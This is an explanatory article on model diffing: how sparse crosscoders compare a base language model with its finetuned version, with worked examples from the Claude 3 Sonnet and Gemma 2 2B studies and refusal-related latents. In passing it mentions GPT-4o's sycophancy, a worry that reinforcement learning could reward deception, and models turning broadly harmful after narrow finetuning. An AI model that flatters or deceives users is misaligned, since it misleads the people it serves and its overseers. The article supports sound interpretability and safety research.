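# Interpreting features that appear in a finetuned model but not its base model

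## What does it mean for a feature to be in the finetuned model but not its base?

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model. It continues text fluently, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because a question in a document may be part of a list. In finetuning, which many papers call "post-training", developers train the same network further on smaller and more selective material, such as example conversations or rankings of better and worse replies. The resulting finetuned model is often a chat assistant.

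Finetuning changes a model's internal computation as well as its output. To study the internal changes, interpretability researchers compare the base and finetuned models and look for features that only the finetuned model has. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Out of a million candidate features, they found between four and five thousand that seemed to belong only to the finetuned model, and they could not readily interpret most of them. The reason depends partly on what these candidates are and what it means to say that the base model lacks them.

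### Activations, directions and superposition

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation. The next layer takes that vector as input and adds to it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers.

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the user wanting something dangerous. A single number in the activation rarely corresponds to one feature. Most researchers instead work from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes as the assumption that networks represent concepts as distinct directions in activation space. The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activation lies along its direction.

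In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones, and treated the difference as a "truthfulness direction". Adding this vector to an activation shifted the model's verdict on a statement towards "true", and subtracting it shifted the verdict towards "false". In the base version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, these interventions produced between 61 and 83 percent of the largest possible shift, depending on the test set.

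A space of 2,304 dimensions holds only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and text contains far more than 2,304 things worth representing. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in more features by using directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, since an activation that carries one feature also registers faintly on others. As Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, this works only if each feature is active on a small number of inputs, so that few features interfere with one another on any one token.

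### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Because of superposition, nobody can read the features off the axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover them. It learns a dictionary of latents, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Its encoder computes a strength *f* for every latent, with negative values set to zero. Its decoder then adds up the active ones:

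ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, b is a constant vector, D is the number of latents, and dⱼ is the decoder vector of latent j, the direction that this latent contributes when it is active. Training adjusts all the parts to make the following sum small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_D‖d_D‖)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activation h. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. Some SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. Minder and colleagues trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B that covered two models at once, with about 100 latents active at a time.

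Take an activation with only two numbers, h = (3.1, 3.9), from the end of a request for bomb-making instructions. Let b be zero, and let the dictionary hold three latents with decoder vectors of length 1:

| Latent | Decoder vector |
|---|---|
| asks for instructions | (1, 0) |
| dangerous subject | (0, 1) |
| refusal | (0.6, 0.8) |

The refusal latent alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.02. The other two latents, at strengths 3.1 and 3.9, reconstruct the activation exactly, but their total strength is 7. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.52 for the single latent and 0.70 for the pair, so training favours the single latent. With λ at 0.005, the losses are 0.045 and 0.035, so training favours the pair.

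The model and its activation were the same in both settings, but the dictionary represented the activation as a refusal in one and as a dangerous request for instructions in the other. It therefore helps to distinguish a *feature*, which belongs to the model, from a *latent*, which belongs to the dictionary. A latent is a candidate for a feature, and may match a real one, merge several, or cover part of one. The literature uses these terms loosely. Lindsey and colleagues call the units of their dictionary "features", while Minder and colleagues call theirs "latents". Much of the later dispute is about findings that hold for the latents but may not hold for the features.

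### Why compare the two models at all

Finetuning typically uses far less computing power than pretraining, so Minder and colleagues expect its changes to be limited in scope and easier to understand than the whole model. This is less likely to hold for models whose developers use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning after pretraining, but it is a reasonable starting assumption.

The changes also matter more than their size suggests. Finetuning makes a model useful as an assistant, but it can also introduce unwanted traits. Minder and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and worry that reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward deception. Lindsey and colleagues add that, according to many theoretical arguments about risk, finetuned models are more likely to be dangerous than base models.

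This kind of comparison is called model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, so that they can review an update without rereading the whole program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that a comparison with the previous version might have flagged, before release, the sycophancy that emerged in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. This is a conjecture, because the project behind the post compared only open models. Diffing is still attractive because it might reveal problems that nobody has thought to test for with a benchmark.

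Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group that, as far as they know, first stated the problem in 2018. Chris Olah, a member of that team and later a co-author of the crosscoder note, presented the idea as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Researchers had compared neural networks long before then, but much of that work measured how similar two networks' representations were overall, while a safety reviewer needs to know what the differences are.

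### Four meanings of "absent"

Most of the work here uses a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that rebuilds both models' activations from one set of latents and gives each latent a separate decoder vector for each model. Someone who then reports that a feature is absent from the base model could be making any of four claims:

- **No decoder vector.** The dictionary gives the latent a base decoder vector of length zero, or close to it.
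- **No trace in the activations.** The latent explains nothing in what the base model computes on the texts where the latent is active.
- **Not used on this input.** The base model has the concept and uses it elsewhere, but not on the text in question.
- **No effect on output.** The direction is there in the base model's activations, and the later layers do nothing with it.

None of these shows where the difference came from. Anthropic says of its own method that a feature exclusive to one model may result from a deliberate decision by the developers or from an accident of the training data.

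The four can differ greatly, as refusal shows. Suppose the activation in the example above came from a finetuned model, a crosscoder reconstructs it using the refusal latent at strength 5, and that latent's base decoder vector is zero. The latent is then a *finetuned-only latent* (also called "chat-only" or "model-exclusive"). Minder and colleagues found such latents in Gemma 2 2B, including one that is active on requests for harmful instructions.

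Now suppose the base model's activation on the same token is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the refusal direction at a fifth of the strength. The crosscoder can still end up with no base decoder vector for this direction. If the penalty is large, including a small contribution may increase the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder leaves (0.6, 0.8) in the error. Alternatively, other latents may reconstruct it, as "asks for instructions" and "dangerous subject" could in the example. Minder and colleagues identified both causes in the training objective of the original crosscoder. In both cases, the base model has the direction even though the dictionary has no base decoder vector for it.

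To check for a trace of the latent in the base model, we compare the latent's contribution with the activations of both models. The latent contributes (3, 4) in the finetuned model. The best-fitting multiple of (3, 4) is 0.2 for the base activation and just under 1 for the finetuned activation. The ratio is therefore about 0.2, whereas a latent with no trace in the base would score 0. Minder and colleagues call this test latent scaling, and they fit the multiples over many tokens at once. Even a score of 0 has a limit, because tokens on which the latent has strength zero do not affect the best multiple, so the test cannot detect anything the base model does on those tokens.

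A finetuned-only latent may represent a concept that the base model already has and uses elsewhere. Suppose the base model's activation on a request for help building a bomb has no refusal component, but the base model does represent refusal when it reads a novel in which a clerk turns a customer away. The crosscoder might then learn two latents with the same direction, a shared one for the novel and a finetuned-only one for the user's request. The second would get a perfect score on latent scaling, even though finetuning had only extended an existing concept to a new context. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that their method cannot distinguish a new latent from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted. Lindsey and colleagues describe a comparison that addresses this possibility more directly, in which an SAE trained on the base model is applied to both models on the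 same prompt to find the latents that are active in only one of them.

In the last case, the base model's activation on the bomb request is (3, 4), much like the finetuned model's, but the base model does not refuse. A crosscoder at this layer would class the latent as shared, while someone who looked only at the replies would say that finetuning had added refusal. Both would be right about what they measured, because finetuning changed later layers, which a comparison of activations at this layer does not cover. To detect the change, researchers have to intervene, for instance by adding the direction to the activations (steering) and checking whether the output changes.

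Real base models fall between these cases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that base models already show the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts, although refusal is thought to come from finetuning. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which sorts activations into regions around example prompts, reports that the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B separate some harmful prompts from benign ones, though not cleanly. It also reports that a prompt can fall in a region containing only harmful prompts without the model refusing it, so representing harm is evidently different from declining to help.

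Du and colleagues' findings appear to contradict Arditi and colleagues', but both can be true because the two groups made different comparisons. Arditi and colleagues took a refusal direction from the chat model and looked for it in the base. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction separately for the base and finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each time from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The two directions had very low cosine similarity (a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). This doesn't rule out Arditi and colleagues' result, since many different directions can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in a space of thousands of dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar finding to Du and colleagues'. The moral representations it describes form in pretraining and persist afterward,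 while the "gate" that triggers refusal has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its precursor, about twice the chance level.

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B also has a refusal direction that affects its output. The model opened its reply with a refusal phrase on 21 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 98 percent for the finetuned version. When Du and colleagues added the base model's direction to its activations on harmless prompts, its refusals rose from 1 percent to 59 percent. Adding the same direction to the finetuned model produced refusals on only 8 percent of harmless prompts, while adding the finetuned model's own direction produced refusals on all of them. The base model can therefore refuse, though it seldom does, and it relies on a direction that has little effect on the finetuned model.

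"The refusal feature" is a simplification, because a model can have several. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different sets of prompts and breaks them down into SAE latents. Minder and colleagues found several refusal latents with different triggers, including one that is strongly active when a user insults the French but inactive on a question about building a bomb. A claim that refusal is absent from a base model therefore needs to specify which latent or direction is absent, and in what sense.

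## How does a crosscoder find features that only one model has?

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all the models or layers being compared, so researchers don't have to match latents after training. They would have to if they trained a separate SAE on each model and searched the finetuned model's dictionary for latents with no counterpart in the base model's. SAE training is partly random, so a latent may lack a counterpart simply because the two training runs went differently. Lindsey and colleagues describe the same difficulty for SAEs trained on different layers of one model. In theory, researchers could group the matching latents afterwards, but the randomness makes this hard in practice.

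Lindsey and colleagues first built crosscoders to follow features through the layers of one model, then applied them to pairs of models. In both cases, a latent counts as the same feature in two places because it is active on the same text. It can therefore have different directions in the base and finetuned models. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues fitted a single dictionary to all layers of a model, which required a feature to keep the same direction throughout.

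### One strength, two decoder vectors

Researchers run the same text through both models and record each model's activation at a chosen layer for every token. A base model and its finetuned version normally divide text into the same tokens, so the activations come in pairs. For each pair, the crosscoder's encoder computes one strength for every latent *j*:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ · hᵇᵃˢᵉ + eⱼᶠᵗ · hᶠᵗ + cⱼ)

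Here hᵇᵃˢᵉ and hᶠᵗ are the two activations, the vectors eⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ and eⱼᶠᵗ hold the encoder's weights for each model, cⱼ is a constant, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A reply in the discussion under *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) describes this more simply as joining the two activations end to end and training an SAE on the result. For Gemma 2 2B, two vectors of 2,304 numbers become one of 4,608. Details vary between papers. For example, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) averages the two models' contributions instead of adding them.

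The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation separately. It uses the same strengths for both, but a different set of decoder vectors:

ĥᵇᵃˢᵉ = bᵇᵃˢᵉ + f₁d₁ᵇᵃˢᵉ + f₂d₂ᵇᵃˢᵉ + …

ĥᶠᵗ = bᶠᵗ + f₁d₁ᶠᵗ + f₂d₂ᶠᵗ + …

Suppose again that activations have only two numbers and that the constants are zero. On the last token of a request for bomb-making instructions, the base model's activation is (0, 2) and the finetuned model's is (3, 6). Two latents are enough to rebuild both:

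| Latent | Strength | Base decoder vector | Finetuned decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous subject | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| refusal | 5 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

For the base model, the sum is 2 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0, 0) = (0, 2). For the finetuned model, it is 2 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 6).

The refusal latent's strength of 5 on this token applies to both models, so the crosscoder can keep refusal out of the base reconstruction only by giving the latent a base decoder vector of zero length. If that vector were also (0.6, 0.8), the base reconstruction would be (3, 6) instead of (0, 2), and the squared error would be 25. Researchers therefore look for exclusive latents in the decoder. The encoder is less informative because a latent can take part of its strength from the base model's activation and still add nothing to the base reconstruction.

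The comparison also depends on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are much longer than the other's, errors in reconstructing them dominate training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* therefore rescales both models' activations to the same median length. Rescaling is especially important there because the paper compares models from different developers, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Scale can also matter when comparing a base model with its finetuned version. Minder and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B's chat version has longer activations than its base version, and that the chat decoder vectors of shared latents tended to be longer as a result.

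### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss small, averaged over many tokens:

‖hᵇᵃˢᵉ − ĥᵇᵃˢᵉ‖² + ‖hᶠᵗ − ĥᶠᵗ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dⱼᶠᵗ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The L1 penalty now multiplies each latent's strength by the sum of its two decoder vectors' lengths. In the example, the penalty is 4λ for "dangerous subject", which has a vector of length 1 in each model, and 5λ for "refusal", which has a vector of length 1 only in the finetuned model.

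Instead of adding the lengths of the two decoder vectors, a designer could treat them as one long vector and penalise its length, √(‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖² + ‖dⱼᶠᵗ‖²). Lindsey and colleagues say this might seem the natural choice. The two penalties differ most when a latent is strong in one model and almost absent from the other.

Suppose the refusal latent has strength 5 and a finetuned decoder vector of length 1, λ is 0.1, and the base model's activation contains a trace of the refusal direction, of length 0.04. To rebuild the trace, the latent needs a base decoder vector of length 0.008, which reduces the squared error by 0.0016. When the penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, the base vector increases the penalty by 0.1 × 5 × 0.008 = 0.004. This is more than the reduction in error, so the base decoder vector stays at zero. When the penalty uses the joint length, it increases by only about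 0.000016, a hundredth of the reduction in error, so the latent gets a short base decoder vector.

Under the sum, a given increase in a latent's base decoder length always adds the same penalty, whereas under the joint length, the first small increase adds almost none if the latent's decoder vector in the finetuned model is already long. The joint length also penalizes latents shared by both models less. A latent with a vector of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of 1.41 per unit of activation, compared with 2 under the sum.

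Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that, in practice, summing the decoder vectors' lengths separately encourages latents with a substantial decoder vector in only one model, while using their joint length does not produce such latents. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum throughout, though they note that the joint version better balances reconstruction error against the number of active latents. They suggest the joint version when finding model-specific features isn't necessary.

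Training makes exclusive latents possible, but the loss doesn't label latents as exclusive or shared. Researchers sort them afterwards by comparing the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors for the two models.

### Measuring how one-sided a latent is

The length of a single decoder vector means little by itself. If a latent's strength doubled on every token and both its decoder vectors halved in length, the reconstructions and the penalty would stay the same. The ratio between the two lengths would also stay the same, so it is the ratio that researchers use. Minder and colleagues turn it into a score from 0 to 1, the *relative decoder norm* ("norm" is the mathematical term for length):

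relative decoder norm = ½ × (1 + (finetuned norm − base norm) / larger of the two norms)

A score of 1 means the latent has no base decoder vector, 0 means it has no finetuned one, and 0.5 means the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues classify latents from 0.9 to 1 as finetuned-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0 to 0.1 as base-only. Latents between these ranges belong to no group. A latent with a finetuned norm of 2.0 and a base norm of 0.1 scores ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975, so it is finetuned-only. One with norms of 2.0 and 1.6 scores ½ × (1 + 0.4/2.0) = 0.6, which is at the edge of the shared range.

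*Delta-Crosscoder* uses a different formula, although both papers credit the measure to Lindsey and colleagues. It divides the base norm by the sum of the two norms, so a score of 1 means base-only. With the finetuned norm as the numerator instead, the two example latents score 0.952 and 0.556. This version ranks latents in the same order as the other formula and agrees with it at 0, 0.5 and 1, but the same cut-off is stricter with the sum as the denominator.

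Papers also use different cut-offs. Kissane and colleagues count latents scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive only if it scores above 0.95 or below 0.05. The table shows how many times longer the finetuned decoder vector must be than the base one to reach each score.

| Score | Dividing by the larger norm | Dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|
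| 0.7 | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.9 | 5 times | 9 times |
| 0.95 | 10 times | 19 times |

A latent with norms of 2.0 and 0.3, for instance, scores 0.925 on Minder and colleagues' formula, so they count it as finetuned-only, but it would fall below a threshold of 0.95 on either formula. No theory determines where to set the threshold. In a related experiment on a single model, Lindsey and colleagues describe their range of 0.3 to 0.7 as arbitrary. The choice of threshold has little effect if nearly all latents score close to 0, 0.5 or 1, but if many score in between, counts from different papers are hard to compare.

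### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of both the finetuned model and its base model. They wanted to know whether it could separate the features the models share from those only one of them has. If it could, the latents specific to the finetuned model would indicate what the model had learned in finetuning, and those specific to the base model would indicate what it had lost.

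The relative decoder norms fell into three groups that the researchers call obvious: base-only, shared and finetuned-only. The base-only and finetuned-only groups each had four to five thousand latents and together made up at most 1 percent of the dictionary. Such a small difference between the models is plausible, because Kissane and colleagues had separately found that SAEs trained on a base model largely carry over to its finetuned version.

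Lindsey and colleagues also found three groups of latents when they compared activations within one model, before and after a layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately): latents present only before the MLP, latents present on both sides, and latents the MLP had newly computed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later produced three groups from artificial activations in which they had planted shared and exclusive features, so a crosscoder can give this pattern when the exclusive features are real. Minder and colleagues dispute that the pattern is good evidence of real differences in language models, and attribute the clean separation to the crosscoder's loss.

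Because finetuning starts from the base model's weights, the two decoder vectors of a shared latent can also be compared by direction. Lindsey and colleagues found that the vectors were closely aligned for almost all shared latents, which they took as a sign that these latents represented the same concept and had the same function in both models. For a few thousand latents, however, the two directions were largely unrelated or even opposed. The researchers did not examine these in depth, but suspected that the finetuned model was using an old concept in a new way. The relative decoder norm does not detect such changes, because two vectors can be equally long and still point in different directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found similar latents in smaller models and report that they were often active on single tokens in specific contexts.

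Some of the exclusive latents looked meaningful. Lindsey and colleagues single out several finetuned-only latents, along with base-only latents for conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One base-only latent was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. A base model has to be able to continue such dialogues, while a model finetuned to act as Claude has less need to represent that assistant. Kissane and colleagues suggest that finetuning may need to "delete" such outdated representations and replace them.

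A commenter on their post suggests another possible explanation for base-only latents. If finetuning made a feature active on every token, the feature would no longer vary with the text, and the crosscoder could absorb it into the constant vector bᶠᵗ. The finetuned decoder vector would then be close to zero even though the feature was always active in the finetuned model. This is conceivable for a feature such as "an assistant is speaking", but the commenter gives no test of it.

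Lindsey and colleagues say they cherrypicked these examples and that most of the latents were hard to interpret. They often found clear ones by searching among the latents active on tokens of interest, so they call the picture mixed. They presented the note as preliminary work, to be read like results shown at a lab meeting.

### The replication on Gemma 2 2B

Outside researchers could not inspect Claude's activations, but Kissane and colleagues soon repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and published the trained crosscoder and its code. Their dictionary was much smaller, with 16,384 latents. They trained it on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half from the Pile, a large collection of documents, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots. They chose most of the training settings by intuition, without systematic tuning.

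The text had to suit both models. Chat models expect special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, but Gemma's official format often made the base model malfunction. Using that format for the chat model alone would have given the two models different tokens. Kissane and colleagues therefore labelled the speakers with the ordinary words "User" and "Assistant" for both models. They suspected that some chat-specific features might be most active on the special tokens they had left out. Minder and colleagues later found that the template tokens play an important role in the chat-only latents they identified, which supports this suspicion.

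On average, 81 latents were active on each token, and together they explained about 78 percent of the variance in each model's activations. Kissane and colleagues also replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones and ran the rest of each model. This increased prediction error by only about 5 percent as much as replacing the activations with zeros did. The dictionary therefore kept most of what the models needed to predict text, but any difference between the models that lay in the unexplained 22 percent or so of the variance would not show up as a latent.

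The three groups appeared again, and the shared latents again had mostly aligned decoder vectors, with a few exceptions. About 225 latents were chat-only and about 60 were base-only, or 1.4 and 0.4 percent of the dictionary. Kissane and colleagues looked at a handful and, like Lindsey and colleagues, chose the most interesting to show:

- Chat-only latent 2325 seems to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's reply.
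- Base-only latent 12698 seems to be active when the assistant starts to reply to an instruction.
- Shared latent 15 seems to be active at the end of an acronym in parentheses, and makes a closing parenthesis more likely in both models.

The two exclusive latents are active at nearly the same point in a conversation. They might represent different things, or they might be the old and new forms of one feature for the handover from user to assistant. In that case, the crosscoder would have split the feature in two because finetuning changed when it is active.

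Mishra-Sharma and colleagues considered a similar explanation after repeatedly finding almost as many base-only as finetuned-only latents in Anthropic's models. Interpretable latents in both groups tended to be active in similar contexts, such as text about chatbot behaviour. When the researchers planted different numbers of exclusive features in artificial data, the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions, so the method does not require equal numbers. The chat transcripts in the training text were not the cause either, since removing them cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent but left the two groups about equal.

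They then generated artificial activations from a common pool of features and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once appeared as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. Finetuning could therefore produce similar numbers of exclusive latents by changing when existing features are active, without adding or removing any concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider this a plausible partial explanation but the question still open. It would not explain the imbalance in Gemma, where the counts were 225 and 60. Kissane and colleagues could not explain that imbalance and thought it might come from their training setup.

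The number of finetuned-only latents also depends heavily on how researchers build the crosscoder. When Minder and colleagues trained one with an L1 penalty on the same two Gemma models, they counted 3,176 chat-only latents, about 14 times as many as Kissane and colleagues had found. Their tests indicated that most of these were not specific to the chat model.

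## How do researchers work out what such a feature represents?

A trained crosscoder gives each latent two decoder vectors and a strength on every token, but no description. Researchers write the description, usually by finding what the texts that activate the latent have in common. They can also examine how the latent affects the model's output, which sometimes leads to a different description.

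### Reading the texts where a latent is active

Researchers usually run the models and the crosscoder over a large collection of text and record how strongly the latent activates on each token. They then read short excerpts, starting with the strongest activations, with the active tokens highlighted. If the first twenty excerpts all contain jokes, the latent may represent humour.

The excerpts that activate a latent most strongly can mislead, because they show only the extreme cases. Suppose a latent responds to any question about emotions, but most strongly to questions about the chatbot's own emotions. The top twenty excerpts might all be about the chatbot, and a researcher who read only those would describe the latent too narrowly. Minder and colleagues therefore sampled texts from five ranges of activation strength, from under a quarter of the latent's maximum to above 95 percent of it.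 They read the samples by hand, guessed what the latent represented, and wrote new texts to confirm or refine the guess. The new texts are essential because a guess will almost always fit the excerpts it was based on.

### Starting from a latent or from a token

A researcher can inspect finetuned-only latents at random, or pick a token of interest, such as the first word of a refusal, and look at the latents active there. Lindsey and colleagues often found clear latents in Claude 3 Sonnet by starting from tokens, but they give no counts for either approach, so the size of the difference is unclear.

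This is probably partly because a token comes with a context. A researcher who starts from excerpts of twenty unrelated documents has to consider whether they share a subject, a grammatical form, a layout or a position in the text. Someone who starts from the first word of a refusal already knows what the user asked and how the model replied. The latent might represent the danger in the request, the decision to refuse or the apologetic tone, and the researcher can choose texts to test each guess. Starting from a token also leaves fewer latents to examine. In the Gemma 2 2B crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, only about 100 of the 73,728 latents are active on a typical token.

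The choice of token also determines which latents the researcher sees. Researchers pick tokens where they expect finetuning to have made a difference they can name. Latents active on those tokens are more likely than others to have an easily named meaning, so they are weak evidence that the remaining latents are as easy to interpret.

Researchers can also rank the latents by a measurement. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after finetuning on narrow harmful data. It compares such a model with one finetuned on benign data from the same domain, so that changes due to the domain cancel out. The 200 latents whose average strength rises most in each domain are treated as candidate causes of the harmful behaviour. A language model describes any candidates that lack a description, and the researchers read the descriptions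 to choose among the candidates. An inaccurate description could lead them to discard an important latent before testing its effect.

### Testing a description with minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect. If the latent's strength changes a lot between them, the latent probably responds to that difference. Minder and colleagues used such pairs on finetuned-only latents from a Gemma 2 2B crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of latents active in place of an L1 penalty. For each text, they report the latent's highest strength on any token.

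Latent 2138 reaches an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Both are short questions about fear, so neither the subject nor the question form explains the gap. Minder and colleagues conclude that the latent represents questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, and that it activates most strongly when the questions are about Gemma itself.

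The pair supports this description, but the verb also changes from past to present. Testing "When were people scared?" would separate the two changes. The latent is also active on the second question, at about a quarter of its strength on the first, so a researcher who recorded only whether it was active would have seen no difference between the questions.

Other latents have cleaner pairs:

| Latent | Description | Stronger text | Weaker text |
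|---|---|---|---|
| 6583 | needs information the model lacks | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| 10925 | request for a summary | summarize a given paragraph (100.6) | critique the same paragraph (16.7) |
| 4622 | request for detail | a detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | a one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |

The gold questions rule out the simplest alternative, that latent 6583 responds to gold or to prices. Latent 4622 has an activation of 80.6 when the user asks for a "lengthy" recipe, nearly as high as for a "detailed" one, so it does not depend on one particular word. Its activation is 19.9 for a "super short" recipe, so its strength broadly follows the amount of detail requested.

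Strength depends on the length of the decoder vector, so these numbers can be compared only within a single latent. A strength of 100.6 on one latent does not necessarily mean more than 57.1 on another.

Several latents have similar descriptions. Latents 14350 and 62019 are both active when the user states something false, but a larger share of 62019's activity is on the tokens that mark boundaries between speakers. For refusal, Minder and colleagues tested four latents on the same four prompts: how to build a bomb, why men are so evil, whether sex should hurt, and a remark about disliking French people.

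| Latent | Description | Strength on the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 70149 | requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 on the bomb question, 0 on the others |
| 7736 | generally sensitive content | between 42 and 65 on all four |
| 24613 | harmful content in the user's message | between 14 and 78 on three, 0 on one |
| 20384 | stereotypes about race, gender and similar groups | 47.9 on the French remark, 53.5 on one other, 0 on the bomb question and the remaining one |

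The descriptions above come from the paper's figures, but its summary table lists different ones for latents 24613 and 20384. According to the table, latent 20384 represents requests for harmful instructions. Its strength of 0 on the bomb question contradicts this, so the description in the figures is almost certainly correct. Readers can check this only because the paper reports the test prompts and strengths along with the descriptions.

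A fifth latent, 38009, is active after the model has refused. It reaches 44.8 after Gemma declines to say something offensive about Swiss people, but that activation could be a response to either the offensive request or the refusal. In another test, the user asks where Paris is and the reply is an apology for being unable to answer. The latent reaches 29.1 even though the request is harmless, so it evidently responds to the refusal itself.

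### When the highlighted token is a template token

Minder and colleagues found that 40 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's finetuned-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the speakers' turns. Template tokens account for 96.6 percent of the activity of latent 38009 and 93.3 percent of the activity of the request-for-detail latent.

Highlighting is much less useful for latents that are active on template tokens. When a latent represents French text, the highlighted words are French, so a researcher can guess its meaning almost at once. When a latent is active on a template token, the same token is highlighted in every excerpt, and that token also appears in every other conversation. The relevant text comes earlier, and the highlighting does not show where. In the test of latent 10925, the text starts with an instruction to summarize, followed by a paragraph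 of about eighty words, and the highlight is on the word "model" in the marker that opens the reply. A researcher who had only the end of that text would see part of a technical paragraph and a turn marker, but not the instruction.

It makes sense for a chat model to store information at template tokens. By the time it reaches the marker that opens its reply, it has processed the whole request and must begin an answer. The first word depends on whether the user wants a summary, has made a false claim or is asking for something dangerous. Template tokens also account for much of the difference in behaviour between the two Gemma models.

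In image models too, a latent can activate most strongly away from what causes it to activate. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes an SAE latent for despair whose strongest activation in one picture is on a patch of background floor. The researchers traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They therefore describe latents by the evidence that causes them to activate instead of the places where they are strongest. Minimal pairs can identify such causes in text. Replacing only "summarize" with "critique" shows that a word at the start of the request drives the latent's activity at the end.

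### Having a language model write and check the description

Researchers can interpret a few dozen latents this way, but a crosscoder may have thousands of finetuned-only latents. Researchers therefore often use one language model (the explainer) to write a description of each latent and another (the scorer) to test the description.

Pipelines differ in which texts they give the explainer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses each latent's ten strongest examples, with the active tokens marked, and asks for a pattern common to all of them. This has the same weakness as reading only the top of the list. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) instead divides a latent's activations into ten bands by strength and uses four examples from each. Minder and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ten examples from each third of the activation range.

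The scorer receives the description and a set of new texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. The result is called a detection score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines a score of this kind as the share of correct predictions:

score = number of texts classified correctly / number of texts

If ten of twenty texts activate the latent, and the scorer correctly classifies eight of those and nine of the other ten, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5.

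The score depends heavily on the texts that do not activate the latent. Suppose the explainer describes latent 4622 as "requests to a chatbot", which is true but too broad. If the ten non-activating texts are random web pages, the scorer can classify all twenty texts correctly, and the description gets a perfect score. If they are requests for one-sentence recipes, the scorer predicts that all twenty activate the latent, and the score falls to 0.5.

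Minder and colleagues chose the harder version, using a separate model that turns text into vectors to find non-activating passages similar in meaning to the activating ones. This matters especially for finetuned-only latents. Many of them are active in chats, so a description as vague as "something to do with chatbots" would often be enough to tell their activating texts from random web pages.

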